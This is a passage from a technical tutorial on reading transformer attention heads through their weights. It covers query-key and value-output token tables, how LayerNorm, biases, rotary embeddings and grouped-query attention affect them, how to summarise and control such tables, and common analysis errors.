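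TransformerLens, a widely used library for this kind of analysis, previously folded LayerNorm automatically when loading a model. The new loader in version 3 keeps the raw weights, so older analysis code can silently produce different tables. *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* explains that the analyst must now request folding with a separate command, and only once per loaded model, because a second call repeats the centring. It also lists OLMo 2 among the models that need separate treatment because their normalisation is elsewhere in the block.

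### Why the standard deviation stays behind

Division by σ(x) cannot move into the weights because σ depends on x. Suppose a token contributes (2, 0, −2, 0) to a four-dimensional stream. Alone, this vector has a standard deviation of 1.41, so normalisation gives (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). If context adds (0, 4, 0, −4), the standard deviation of the sum is 3.16, and the token's share shrinks to (0.63, 0, −0.63, 0). The context cuts the token's contribution by more than half, even though it adds only to entries where the token contributes nothing.

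The usual substitute is to scale each token vector to a norm of sqrt(d_model), where d_model is the width of the residual stream. A vector with mean zero has a standard deviation σ equal to its norm divided by sqrt(d_model), so dividing it by σ always produces a norm of sqrt(d_model). In GPT-2 Small, this norm is about 27.7. McDougall and colleagues scaled the query and key inputs in this way for their layer-10 head.

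This would be exact if the residual vector contained only the token vector. If context adds a vector of the same length at right angles to it, σ rises by a factor of 1.41, and the token's true contribution is about 71 percent of the contribution assumed in the table. An error in the query's σ scales a whole row of token comparisons by the same factor, which makes the softmax flatter or sharper but keeps the ranking. Each key has its own σ, so errors on the key side can change the ranking. Where this matters, the analyst can instead use the average σ for each key token, measured on real text.

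Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested how much language models rely on the varying σ in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced it with a fixed average in every GPT-2 model, one normalisation layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. GPT-2 Small ended with a loss of 3.08 on OpenWebText, against 3.01 for a copy fine-tuned for equally long with LayerNorm intact. The gap for GPT-2 XL was only 0.03. Replacing the normalisation in front of queries, keys and values caused only small jumps in the loss.

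This is encouraging for token tables, but it doesn't show that σ is nearly constant in the original models, because replacing all the layers at once broke the model and the fine-tuning changed the weights. In GPT-2 Medium, the norm of the residual vector at the first position grows from about 500 to about 3,600 in layer 3, far above the norms at other positions. In the model without LayerNorm, it stays between roughly 300 and 500. Baroni and colleagues released their modified models, so an analyst can build tables without approximating σ. The modified models' internals are similar but not identical to the originals', so any finding from them about GPT-2 still needs checking in GPT-2 itself.

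The value-output table has a similar problem at its output end, because a final LayerNorm precedes the unembedding. Baroni and colleagues compared two estimates of each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token in GPT-2 Small. One treated the final σ as fixed, and the other subtracted the head's output and recomputed σ. The average difference was 49 percent of the average effect, and in the model without LayerNorm it was zero. A fixed σ scales every entry in a column of the table equally, so the ranking of output tokens is more reliable than the size of the entries. TransformerLens's developers advise in *further comments* that σ can usually be treated as constant, but that it deserves attention when the circuit under study makes up a substantial fraction of the residual stream's norm.

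### Why the key bias cancels and the query bias does not

With the folded weights, and with σ_i for σ(x_i), the score multiplies out to four terms:

`x_i^T W_QK x_j / (σ_i σ_j) + b_Q^T W_K x_j / σ_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K / σ_i + b_Q^T b_K`

all divided by sqrt(d_head). The two terms that contain b_K do not depend on j, so they add the same amount to the score of every key. Softmax ignores such a shift. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the same attention weights as 9, 6 and 5, because the extra factor of e^5 appears in both the numerator and the denominator. In a model such as GPT-2, the key bias therefore has no effect at all, and the analyst can drop it.

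*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) calls the two surviving terms the comparison term and the self-assertion term. The query-key table approximates the comparison term, `x_i^T W_QK x_j / (σ_i σ_j)`. The self-assertion term, `b_Q^T W_K x_j / σ_j`, depends only on the key, so it gives each key a fixed bonus or penalty whatever the current token is.

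Leaving out the self-assertion term can reverse a conclusion. The invented row for "in" had scores of 4 for "keep", 1 for "it" and 0 for "in". If the self-assertion term adds −3, 0 and 2 to these scores, the totals are 1, 1 and 2. The weight on "keep" falls from 0.94 to 0.21, and "in" now attends mostly to itself.

Including the term takes little computation. For each head, it is a single row with one entry per vocabulary token, which the analyst adds to every row of the table. McDougall and colleagues did this for their layer-10 head and found almost no difference, so they left the biases out. However, other heads in the same model behave differently.

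Because the attention weights sum to one, the value bias adds the same vector to the head's output wherever the head attends. It carries no information about individual tokens, so the analyst can count it as part of the layer's constant output.

### GPT-2's first layer in six terms

Heads in block 0 are the best place to see how much normalisation, biases and position matter. No MLP layer comes before them, so their input is exactly a token embedding e plus a position vector p. GPT-2 learned one position vector for each of its 1,024 positions. There is no need to choose a token vector, so any gap between the table and the head's real attention must come from normalisation, biases or position.

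Kamoda and colleagues put e + p into the comparison and self-assertion terms and obtained six terms, here again without the division by sqrt(d_head):

| Term | Formula | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Token-token | e_i^T W_QK e_j / (σ_i σ_j) | Both tokens |
| Position-position | p_i^T W_QK p_j / (σ_i σ_j) | Both positions |
| Position-token | p_i^T W_QK e_j / (σ_i σ_j) | Query position, key token |
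| Token-position | e_i^T W_QK p_j / (σ_i σ_j) | Query token, key position |
| Key token | b_Q^T W_K e_j / σ_j | Key token |
| Key position | b_Q^T W_K p_j / σ_j | Key position |

The effects of token and position are not fully separated, because each σ is the standard deviation of e + p and so depends on both.

The token-token term is the query-key table with normalisation. Kamoda and colleagues used it to study detokenization, in which early layers join fragments such as "Liber" and "tarian" into one word. For the current token "iens", the highest-scoring key in heads 4 and 7 was " sap", as in "sapiens", and the second highest in head 7 was "Al", as in "Aliens". For " Einstein", the highest-scoring key in head 7 was " Albert".

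Such examples are easy to cherry-pick, so Kamoda and colleagues also scored every head over the whole vocabulary. For each current token, they ranked all 50,257 possible keys by the token-token term. They then used AUROC to measure how well the ranking separated the tokens that precede the current token in OpenWebText from the rest, giving common pairs more weight. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Head 7 averaged 0.88, head 11 0.81 and head 6 0.79. Head 4, whose examples looked convincing, averaged only 0.69.

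Head 1 scored 0.40, worse than chance. Its table has a strong diagonal, meaning it attends to earlier copies of the current token, and a token's usual predecessor is rarely the token itself. Head 1's token-token scores ranged from −47 to 127 before division by sqrt(d_head), compared with −35 to 31 for head 7.

The position terms favour nearby tokens. In heads 1 and 7, the key-position term rises steadily along the text, and since a head can attend only to the current and earlier tokens, the most recent tokens get the highest values. The position-position term oscillates but also peaks close to the current position. Kamoda and colleagues used these two terms alone to predict how attention from position 500 would spread over the preceding tokens. On real text, head 7's attention matched the prediction well. Head 1's did not, because its token-token term is much larger than its position terms.

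They measured the relative importance of the terms by removing each one from the scores and checking how much the attention weights changed. The token-token, key-token, key-position and position-position terms all mattered, while the two mixed terms contributed less. A table of only the token-token term therefore misses three sizeable terms, even in a layer where its token vectors are exact. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) also separates position from content in this layer.

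The key-token term reflects how common a token is. Its rank correlation with token frequency was −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1, so head 7 in particular favours rare tokens whatever the current token is. Rare tokens also have embeddings with larger variance (the rank correlation between variance and frequency was −0.63). Normalisation removes this difference in length, and skipping it overstates the entries for rare tokens, whether positive or negative. The key-token term's preference for rare tokens remains after normalisation because it comes from the direction of the embeddings.

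The first position's vector has a much larger variance than the others, so σ is larger there. The first position's score before normalisation is negative, and dividing it by a large σ brings it close to zero, which puts it above other negative scores. With invented numbers, a score of −8 becomes −2 if σ is four times as large, and softmax turns that 6-point difference into a factor of about 400. Kamoda and colleagues describe this as a switch that raises attention to the key if it is the first token. They suggest that it lets heads use the first token as an attention sink, which receives attention when no other token is a better target. In long texts, the position terms for nearby tokens can outweigh this effect.

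An average σ should therefore exclude the first position. The last position is also unreliable. Its position vector has unusually low variance, probably because the model received little training at that position.

Later layers of GPT-2 cannot be decomposed as neatly, because MLP0 mixes the token and position vectors. One remedy is to compute the token vectors at several positions and check whether the table changes.

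### Rotary embeddings give one table per distance

Most open models since 2023 differ from GPT-2 in several ways that affect the table:

| Model | Position | Query and key biases | Query heads per key head | Normalised queries and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (2019) | Learned vectors | Yes | 1 | No |
| Pythia (2023) | Rotary, on a quarter of each head's dimensions | Yes | 1 | No |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | Rotary | No | 4 | No |
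| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | Rotary | Yes | 7 | No |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | Rotary | No | 4 | Yes |

With rotary position embedding, each head groups the dimensions of its projected queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the standard form that *AdaRoPE* (2026) gives, pair f turns by `θ_f = 10000^(−2f/d_head)` radians per position. When the head takes the dot product of a query and a key, only the difference between their angles matters. For a key τ positions back, and ignoring biases, the score is

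`score_ij = x_i^T (W_Q^T R_τ W_K) x_j / (σ_i σ_j sqrt(d_head))`

where R_τ is the combined rotation for that distance. The single matrix W_QK has become a family of matrices, one for each τ, as *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) also derives. Papers disagree on whether to count the distance as i − j or j − i, and rotating the wrong way produces a plausible but wrong table. Comparing one entry with the score in the running model settles the matter.

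In a head with 128 dimensions, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. Suppose that for a certain query and key, a fast pair contributes 3 cos(τ) at distance τ and a very slow pair contributes a steady 2. The score is 5 at distance 0, about 3.6 at distance 1 and about −1 at distance 3, so the table entry for the same two tokens changes sign with distance.

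*LLM Biases* (2026) shows why an analyst generally cannot remove the effect of distance by subtracting a penalty from every entry. Each pair contributes a wave whose height and starting point depend on the query and key vectors, so distance alone does not determine which of two identical keys gets the higher score. For example, one token pair may score highest when adjacent and another when 20 tokens apart.

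Standard rotary embedding does not change W_OV, so one value-output table covers every distance. *RoVE* (2026) proposes an attention layer that rotates values too, and a head in that layer would also need a separate value-output table for each distance.

### Choosing and averaging distances

A model with a context of 4,096 tokens has 4,096 possible tables per head, but many heads need only a few. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, splits the matrix into its value at distance 0 and a remainder:

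`W_Q^T R_τ W_K = W_Q^T W_K + W_Q^T (R_τ − I) W_K`

Bento then defines ρ to measure the size of the remainder. At each sampled distance, the sum of the squared entries of the remainder is divided by the same sum for W_Q^T W_K, and ρ is the average of these ratios. The sampled distances are powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on) because the rotation speeds are also spaced by constant ratios. For a context of 4,096 tokens, there are 13 sampled distances. If ρ is zero, the scores are the same at every sampled distance, and one table is enough.

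Bento computed ρ for four models without biases, ranging from SmolLM2-135M to Mistral-7B. Induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, had low values. The rank correlation between ρ and a measure of induction ranged from −0.55 to −0.74, and the ten strongest induction heads in each model were all within the lowest 7 to 30 percent. This is encouraging for token tables, which should be most useful for heads that match content.

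A high ρ is harder to interpret, because ρ measures how much the head could respond to distance, and real token vectors may hardly use the directions that rotate most. The analyst can check this by building the tables from actual token vectors at the sampled distances and comparing them. Adding a constant to a whole row doesn't change the softmax output, so it makes sense to subtract the row's mean first. This must be a single mean over all the distances. Keys at different distances compete in the same softmax, so subtracting a separate mean for each distance would erase a real preference for near or far tokens.

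The tables for different distances are easy to average because averaging the rotations first gives the same result. Over distances 1 to 1,000, the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions averages out to almost nothing, while the slowest keeps over 99 percent of its contribution. A broad average therefore shows what the head matches regardless of distance. It is the wrong summary for a head that joins word fragments, because the table that matters for that head is the one at distance 1. It is better to measure how far back the head attends on real text and use the tables for those distances, separately if there are few and as a weighted average if there are many.

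A head's mean query and mean key vectors quickly show its general preference for distance. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) traces how each rotary pair's contribution to the dot product of these two vectors changes with distance. The method misses attention sinks, whose vectors are far from the mean.

Some models rotate only part of each head. The unrotated dimensions then give a table that holds at every distance, and the rotated ones give a correction for each τ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) studies a head with 64 rotated and 192 unrotated dimensions that helps match closing brackets to opening ones. The head's highest attention fell on the matching bracket in 17.6 percent of cases, compared with 15.3 percent using only the unrotated dimensions and 0.04 percent using only the rotated ones.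 For this head, the distance-free table would therefore capture most of the matching.

### Biases in rotary models

Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no bias terms in their linear layers, as Kamoda and colleagues note, so the self-assertion term disappears from the formula. Its effect may remain, because a component shared by all the query vectors acts like a query bias. Averaging each column of the table over common query tokens reveals this effect.

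The argument for dropping the key bias fails in models that combine rotary embedding with biases, such as Pythia and Qwen2.5. With rotation, the term x_i^T W_Q^T b_K becomes x_i^T W_Q^T R_τ b_K, which varies with distance and no longer cancels in the softmax. The key bias can then make a query token attend more to certain distances, regardless of which tokens are there.

### Shared keys

Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several query heads use the same keys and values. In Llama 3 8B, 32 query heads share 8 sets. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) writes the scores with one index h for the query head and another, g, for its group. The matrix for head h at distance τ is

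`(W_Q^h)^T R_τ W_K^g`

and its value-output matrix is W_O^h W_V^g. Each query head still has its own two tables. The analyst has to pair it with the right group, and can multiply the token vectors by W_K^g once for all the heads in it. The sharing also limits how much the heads can differ. If two tokens have the same projected key, no head in the group can tell them apart when deciding where to attend.

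DeepSeek V3 and R1 compute the keys and values of all heads from one compressed vector per token. TransformerLens cannot provide its usual separate access to query, key and value inputs for these models, so the analyst has to assemble the matrices by hand.

### Normalised queries and keys

Qwen3 and Gemma 3 normalise the queries and keys again inside each head, after the projections. The idea goes back to *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020), which replaced the division by sqrt(d_head) with a learned scale. Without that scale, every attention score is a cosine between −1 and 1, and softmax can't concentrate on one key. In a translation test, removing the scale lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from about 32 to 24.5.

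Current models mostly use the version that *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) sets out. The head divides each projected vector by its root mean square S and multiplies it by learned gains, which may differ between dimensions. With rotary embedding applied afterwards, as in Qwen3, the table entry for two token vectors is

`(W_Q e_i)^T diag(γ_q) R_τ diag(γ_k) (W_K e_j) / (S_i S_j sqrt(d_head))`

Each gain has to stay on its own side of R_τ, because scaling two dimensions by different amounts and then rotating them gives a different result from rotating first and then scaling.

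This design makes one approximation unnecessary. Without biases, scaling the residual vector by any positive number scales the projected query by the same number, and dividing by S_i cancels it. The σ of the earlier normalisation therefore cancels in the attention scores, though not in the values. Context can still change S_i, but only through its projection by W_Q. In GPT-2, by contrast, context anywhere in the stream changes σ and rescales the token's contribution, even when the head's projections remove that context.

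## Computing and reading the query-key table

Once the analyst has settled the token vectors, normalisation, biases and position, computing the table takes only a few lines. In this pseudocode each token vector is a column, W_Q, W_K and b_Q are the folded versions, and the sizes are those of GPT-2 Small:

```
E_q, E_k = query and key token vectors         # 768 × 50,257 each
subtract each column's mean, then scale the column to norm sqrt(768)

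Q = (W_Q @ E_q + b_Q) / sqrt(64)               # 64 × 50,257
K = W_K @ E_k                                  # 64 × 50,257

for each block of 1,000 query tokens:
    S = transpose(Q[:, block]) @ K             # 1,000 × 50,257
    save the 20 highest-scoring keys in each row
    save the rank of each token's own score in its row
    discard S
```

Adding b_Q before the multiplication includes the self-assertion term in every row. For a rotary model, the analyst multiplies K by R_τ before running the loop, and repeats both steps for each distance of interest. If the model normalises queries and keys inside the head, the analyst normalises Q and K in the same way directly after the projections.

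### What the table costs

The full table for one head of GPT-2 Small has 50,257 × 50,257 entries, or about 2.5 billion. At four bytes per entry, it takes 10 GB, and the tables for all 144 heads take about 1.5 TB. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one of its tables would take 66 GB.

The factors Q and K have 50,257 × 64 entries each and together take 26 MB. A block of 1,000 rows of the query-key table takes 200 MB, which fits on any modern graphics card, and the card can process all the blocks for one head in well under a second. Computing one row takes about three million multiplications, so an analyst can store only Q and K and compute rows on demand.

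Several properties of the whole table can also be computed from its factors alone. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping such products factored and reordering them where the algebra allows it. For example, the full table has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the 64 × 64 matrix K Q^T. Reordering does not work for every property. Their own library mistakenly used it for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which distorted one published diagram of how heads in different layers connect. The corrected diagram showed more connections. The squared norm can be computed correctly as the trace of (Q Q^T)(K K^T), which also needs only 64 × 64 matrices.

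### What a rank of 64 allows

Each entry in the table is a sum of 64 products, each of which multiplies one number for the query token by one number for the key token. Every row is therefore a weighted combination of the same 64 rows. About 6.4 million numbers determine all 2.5 billion entries, so the head can't store an arbitrary score for every pair.

A head can store patterns that relate one group of tokens to another. If one of the 64 numbers is large for surnames on the query side and large for name endings on the key side, a single product raises the score of every surname with every ending. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) lists the top pairs for a head in layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium, including "Smith" with "ovich", "Jones" with "opoulos" and "Johnson" with "hoff". These combinations hardly ever occur in text, so the head is unlikely to have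 learned the pairs one by one. They more plausibly follow from a broad match between names and parts of names.

A low-rank table can still have a strong diagonal, in which each token scores highest with itself. Two dimensions are enough in principle. If we place all 50,257 tokens at different points on a unit circle and use the same vectors for queries and keys, each token has a dot product of 1 with itself and less than 1 with any other. But the nearest neighbour's dot product is only about 8 billionths lower, so softmax would give both tokens almost the same weight. In 64 dimensions, the vectors can be much farther apart. With random unit vectors, a token's closest match among the 50,000 others has a dot product of around 0.5. So a head can attend mainly to copies of the current token, though it will also give raised scores to some tokens whose vectors happen to lie nearby. Some high entries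 in any real table are probably side effects of this.

### Which scores can be compared

Softmax works on one row at a time, and adding a constant to the whole row doesn't change its output. A score of 9 in one row and 7 in another therefore doesn't show that the first query attends more strongly to its key. Elhage and colleagues point out that query-key weights are not comparable between queries and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them. Differences within a row are meaningful, since a key that scores 3 points above another gets about 20 times as much attention from that query.

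Columns can mislead for a different reason. Some keys score high with every query, through the self-assertion term or because all the queries share a component. These keys do attract attention in the running model, but they hide what is specific to each pair. Here is an example with invented scores, with queries in rows and keys in columns:

| Query | Michael | Albert | Isaac | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
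| Jackson | 7 | 0 | −1 | 10 |
| Einstein | 1 | 6 | −1 | 10 |
| Newton | 9 | 8 | 13 | 18 |

"Copyright" comes first in every row, and "Newton" with "Michael" has a higher score than "Jackson" with "Michael". To separate the effects, the analyst first subtracts each row's average, which is 4 for "Jackson" and "Einstein" and 12 for "Newton". The columns then have averages of −1, −2, −3 and 6. Subtracting those as well gives:

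| Query | Michael | Albert | Isaac | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Einstein | −2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Newton | −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |

With the row and column averages subtracted, the table shows that the head matches surnames to first names. Subtracting the row averages doesn't affect the attention predicted from the table, but subtracting the column averages does. If a text contains all four keys, "Jackson" puts about 95 percent of its attention on "Copyright", as the first table predicts. If "Copyright" is absent, nearly all the attention goes to "Michael". The analyst needs the uncentred columns to predict attention and the centred ones to see which pairs the head prefers.

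Neither step requires the full table. Subtracting the average column of K from every column of K makes all the row averages zero, and doing the same with Q makes the column averages zero. Since b_Q is part of every column of Q, centring Q removes the self-assertion term along with everything else the queries have in common. A plain average weights very rare tokens as heavily as "the", so weighting tokens by their frequency in text is usually better.

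### Summaries of a whole table

The most direct summary is a list of the top keys for each query. This is better than listing the highest entries in the whole table, which compares scores across rows. Elhelo and Geva identify two problems with such global lists. Tokens with long embedding vectors get large scores, and the top entries may all come from a few rows. For the value-output tables they studied, they instead selected the tokens whose vectors W_OV lengthens by the largest factor, then listed the top outputs for each. In GPT-2 XL, the two methods produced almost entirely different sets of pairs, with an average overlap of 0.01 (shared pairs divided by all pairs in either set).

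For a query-key table, a natural counterpart is to select the rows whose scores vary most. If a query's scores are all nearly equal, its top 20 keys score barely higher than the rest. Finding the rows with the largest variance takes little compute, because the variance of a row is q^T C q, where q is the query's column in Q and C is the 64 × 64 covariance matrix of the columns of K.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses a simpler summary that ranks tokens individually rather than in pairs. It projects each token's unembedding vector onto the subspace that a head's weight matrix spans and lists the tokens with the longest projections. Applied to W_Q or W_K, this indicates which tokens the head can read well on the query or key side. It ignores how strongly the weights scale each direction within the subspace, so a token may rank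 high and still have little effect on the attention scores.

Reading individual entries often takes outside knowledge. For example, "Israel", "K" and "nes" make sense together only to someone who knows that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. For one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues suggest typing a puzzling combination into a search engine and looking at the autocompletions. They also warn that a score near zero may mean only that another head already handles the pair.

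**Diagonal rank** is the usual statistic for heads that may match a token with itself. For each token, the analyst ranks its score with itself against the other scores in its row, then reports how often that score comes first. In a random table, this would happen for about one token out of the 50,257. Counting how often the score is in the top 10 also includes tokens that lose first place to the same word with a capital letter or a leading space. Ranks leave out the margin, so a token that beats the runner-up by 0.01 counts as much as one that beats it by 10, though only the second will dominate the softmax. The median gap between the diagonal entry and the highest other entry is therefore worth reporting too.

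A third kind of summary compares the table with **bigram counts**, which record how often one token directly follows another in a corpus. The comparison can be made in two directions, which test for different kinds of heads. A head that joins word fragments should give high scores to keys that often come just before the query, as Kamoda and colleagues found for some heads in GPT-2's first layer. A copying head should instead prefer keys that often come just after the query. Elhage and colleagues found this in their one-layer models, where copying heads attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. An analyst who tests only one direction may wrongly conclude that a head is unrelated to bigrams. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a link between attention and next-token statistics. In its analysis of training, the learned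 association between two tokens depends on how strongly one correlates with the other's next-token distribution, and a model learns to attend to an earlier token when that token correlates with the next token the model expects.

### Controls

A summary statistic is hard to interpret without knowing its value for an uninteresting head. The first comparison is with the other heads in the model. If half of them have a strong diagonal, the cause may be the token vectors rather than any particular head. Replacing W_Q and W_K with random matrices of the same shape and scale tests this more directly, because any pattern that survives must come from the vectors. Elhelo and Geva used randomly initialised heads to choose a threshold for their value-output tables. They counted a head as implementing a relation, such as country to capital, only if its table had the right answer near the top for at least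 15 percent of the pairs.

Another control shuffles the token labels of the columns while leaving the scores alone. This destroys any relation between particular tokens and shows how large a statistic can be by chance. For bigram agreement, the labels should be shuffled only among tokens of similar frequency. Common tokens precede almost every token, so a head that favours common keys will seem to agree with the bigram counts even if it ignores the query. That head would look special compared with a full shuffle, but not compared with a shuffle within frequency bands. Shuffled tables can also be used to check themes found by reading the lists. If someone who doesn't know which lists are real finds as many themes in the shuffled ones, the themes are not evidence of a relation between tokens.

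When the queries are unembedding vectors, the diagonal needs a same-token baseline, because GPT-2 uses the same vectors as its raw embeddings. If W_Q and W_K are similar, a token's score with itself is close to the squared length of its projection, which is always positive and usually large. A head that matches similar vectors of any kind would therefore also have a strong diagonal.

McDougall and colleagues' second table for their layer-10 head uses effective embeddings on both sides and serves as this baseline. If the head only matched similar vectors, the diagonal should have been at least as strong as in the first table, but it was much weaker. They add that the setup is idealised and does not fully represent the head's real inputs. The confound is smaller in a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, but the baseline takes little enough compute to run anyway.

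### An early attempt with embeddings alone

Dar and colleagues applied this kind of reading to all the weight matrices in every layer of GPT-2 Medium. They used raw embeddings and left out LayerNorm, biases and MLP0. Their query-key table is W_E^T W_QK W_E, which is also the formula for a one-layer model, but they justified it differently.

They treated any residual vector h as a list of vocabulary scores, W_E^T h, and looked for the matrix that acts on two such lists as W_QK acts on the vectors. This requires a matrix P that recovers the vector from its list, so that h = P^T W_E^T h. The exact table is then P W_QK P^T. In practice they replaced P with W_E^T, because people read only the top of a list, and the exact inverse works badly once the rest is cut off. To test this, they cut the lists for 300 random vectors to 1,000 entries and recomputed the vectors' dot products from the shortened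 lists. The results had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the true values when they used W_E^T and 0.10 when they used the exact inverse. The exact inverse did better with much longer lists.

Dar and colleagues chose some of GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads by hand and printed the 50 highest-scoring pairs for each. Many of the value-output lists have an obvious theme, such as geography ("Kuala" with "Lumpur"), gender or British spelling. Some query-key lists do too. One head in layer 0 has only pairs of numbers, and one in layer 19 mostly has years. Others are harder to interpret, and they show why centring matters. In a list from layer 16, more than a dozen of the 50 pairs have "hindsight" as the second token, with partners as unrelated as "didn", "Jinn" and "ECA". In another, from layer 17, the first token is "legal", "Legal" or "legally" in 21 pairs. Such repetition, especially with unrelated partners,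 suggests that the token's row or column average is inflating the scores. For some heads, Dar and colleagues also removed pairs of identical tokens, or kept only tokens that occur in a collection of film reviews. Both filters make the lists more readable, but the first hides the diagonal.

They offered several kinds of evidence that the vocabulary is a sensible basis for reading weights:

| Test | Result | Bearing on query-key tables |
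|---|---|---|
| Run 60 film reviews and compare the top tokens of the most active weight vectors with those of the residual stream | More overlap than with randomly chosen residual vectors | None directly, since the test used MLP, value and output weights |
| Compare the top tokens of each dimension of W_Q with those of the same dimension of W_K | More overlap than after shuffling the pairs within a layer | Direct, but without measuring attention |
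| Match the layers of two BERT models trained from different random seeds | Layers tended to match their counterparts in vocabulary space, while matching without the projection looked random | Supports the basis, not particular entries |
| Move residual vectors from GPT-2 Medium into a sentiment classifier based on GPT-2 Small | 3 of 11 runs reached about 70 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 | None directly |

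Only the second test is about how queries relate to keys, and its result is hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues note that the individual dimensions of queries and keys have no special status. In GPT-2, applying the same rotation to both leaves every attention score unchanged but changes which dimensions are paired. The overlap is evidence that the weights link related tokens, but it doesn't establish that a given pair's score predicts attention. Fine-tuning provides some further support. When Dar and colleagues trained the top three layers of GPT-2 Small to classify film reviews, the changes in W_Q and W_K often corresponded to words such as "amazing" and "masterpiece".

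Later work has mostly criticised what the method leaves out. Dar and colleagues justified ignoring LayerNorm by arguing that it changes a vector's length but not its direction, but differences in σ between keys can reorder the entries in a row. Kamoda and colleagues included LayerNorm in full, along with the self-assertion term, which is lost when the biases are dropped. Elhelo and Geva replaced the global lists, but only on the value-output side, and listed W_QK as future work.

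The deeper objection is to the assumption that vectors inside the model can be read in vocabulary space. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this the primary limitation of vocabulary projection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) likewise argues that heads compute in a space that differs from vocabulary space, particularly after the first layers. Using an effective embedding or a context-free residual state partly answers this objection for queries and keys, because it includes the earlier layers' effect on each token, which raw embeddings at layer 16 omit. The lists from GPT-2 Medium are therefore best treated as hypotheses about those heads, and the layer-0 list is the best supported.

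### Common errors and their signs

Because the multiplication always produces a full table, mistakes rarely cause an error message. Many of them leave recognisable traces:

| Mistake | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Queries and keys swapped | Word fragments match in the wrong order, with "sap" attending to "iens". The diagonal entries are unchanged, so the diagonal can't reveal the mistake. |
| Division by sqrt(d_head) left out | Rankings are right, but scores are 8 times too large in GPT-2 Small, and softmax puts nearly all the weight on one key. |
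| Token vectors not normalised | Tokens with long vectors, often rare ones, crowd both ends of the rows. |
| Query bias left out | The table looks sensible, but on real text the head keeps attending to a few keys that the table ranks low. |
| Raw embeddings used for a later head | Rows look like noise, or a diagonal appears that vanishes with effective embeddings. |
| One ranking for the whole table | A few query tokens fill the list. |
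| Column averages left in when looking for pairs | The same few keys lead almost every row. |
| Wrong rotary distance or direction | A head that reliably attends to the previous token shows no pattern, or a pattern appears only when the sign of τ is reversed. |
| Query head paired with the wrong key group | The statistics resemble those of a random head, although the head attends selectively on real text. |
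| Padding or never-trained tokens included | Many rows or columns are nearly identical. |
| Scores stored in 16-bit bfloat16 format | Ranks contain many ties, because scores between 64 and 128 are rounded to steps of 0.5. |

An analyst can catch most coding mistakes by passing a few pairs of token vectors through the model's own code for the head and comparing the resulting scores with the table. In a model such as GPT-2, the key bias adds a constant to each row, so the analyst should compare differences between keys in the same row, which should agree up to rounding error. Both sides of the comparison use the same token vectors, so the check can't show whether those vectors resemble the head's inputs on real text.

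## From the value-output path to predicted tokens

A query-key table shows where a head attends. To see how that attention changes the prediction, the analyst follows the head's output to the unembedding. This gives a value-output table, which is easier to read than the query-key table because each entry is a change in a logit.

### The effective value-output table

Let W_U include the final LayerNorm's centring and learned weights, and let σ_out be the final standard deviation at position i. Ignoring biases, the head's direct contribution to the logits at that position is

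`(1 / σ_out) Σ_j A_ij W_U W_OV x_j / σ_j`

To get a table over tokens, the analyst assumes that the head puts all its attention on one position, which leaves one term in the sum. The analyst also assumes that this position holds nothing but its token, so that a token vector can replace x_j, and that σ_out is constant. With MLP0's output as the token vector, the result is

`W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E)`

Gould and colleagues call this product the effective OV circuit. Any other token vector, such as the context-free residual state, can replace MLP0(W_E). Reading the table as the head's effect on the prediction also assumes that no later layer acts on the head's output.

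As in the one-layer case, columns stand for attended tokens and rows for output tokens, so the row for "Tuesday" lists how much each attended token would raise or lower the logit of "Tuesday". Elhelo and Geva use row vectors, which swaps the roles of rows and columns.

Adding a constant to a whole column doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so the analyst should subtract each column's mean before comparing entries along a row. Dividing the entries by the average σ_out, measured where the head is active, converts them to approximate logits. Their sizes are still less reliable than their ranking within a column, because the actual σ_out varies.

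### Combining the two tables

Let S be the query-key table and V the value-output table. When the current token is b, the head changes the logit of an output token c by

`Σ_j A_ij V(c, t_j),  where A_ij = exp S(b, t_j) / Σ_k exp S(b, t_k)`

An attention head applies the softmax to the scores S(b, a) before multiplying by the entries V(c, a) for each attended token a. Suppose, as an invented example, that the current token gives "Paris" a score of 2 and "the" a score of 5, and the row for "France" has +3 for "Paris" and +0.1 for "the". Softmax gives "Paris" a weight of only 0.05, so the contributions to "France" are about 0.14 from "Paris" and 0.10 from "the". Multiplying the scores directly would give 6 and 0.5, wrongly suggesting a large boost to "France", nearly all of it from "Paris".

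The products also change under shifts in the scores that don't affect the model's output. For example, subtracting 3 from both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the product for "Paris" becomes −3, as if the head suppressed "France".

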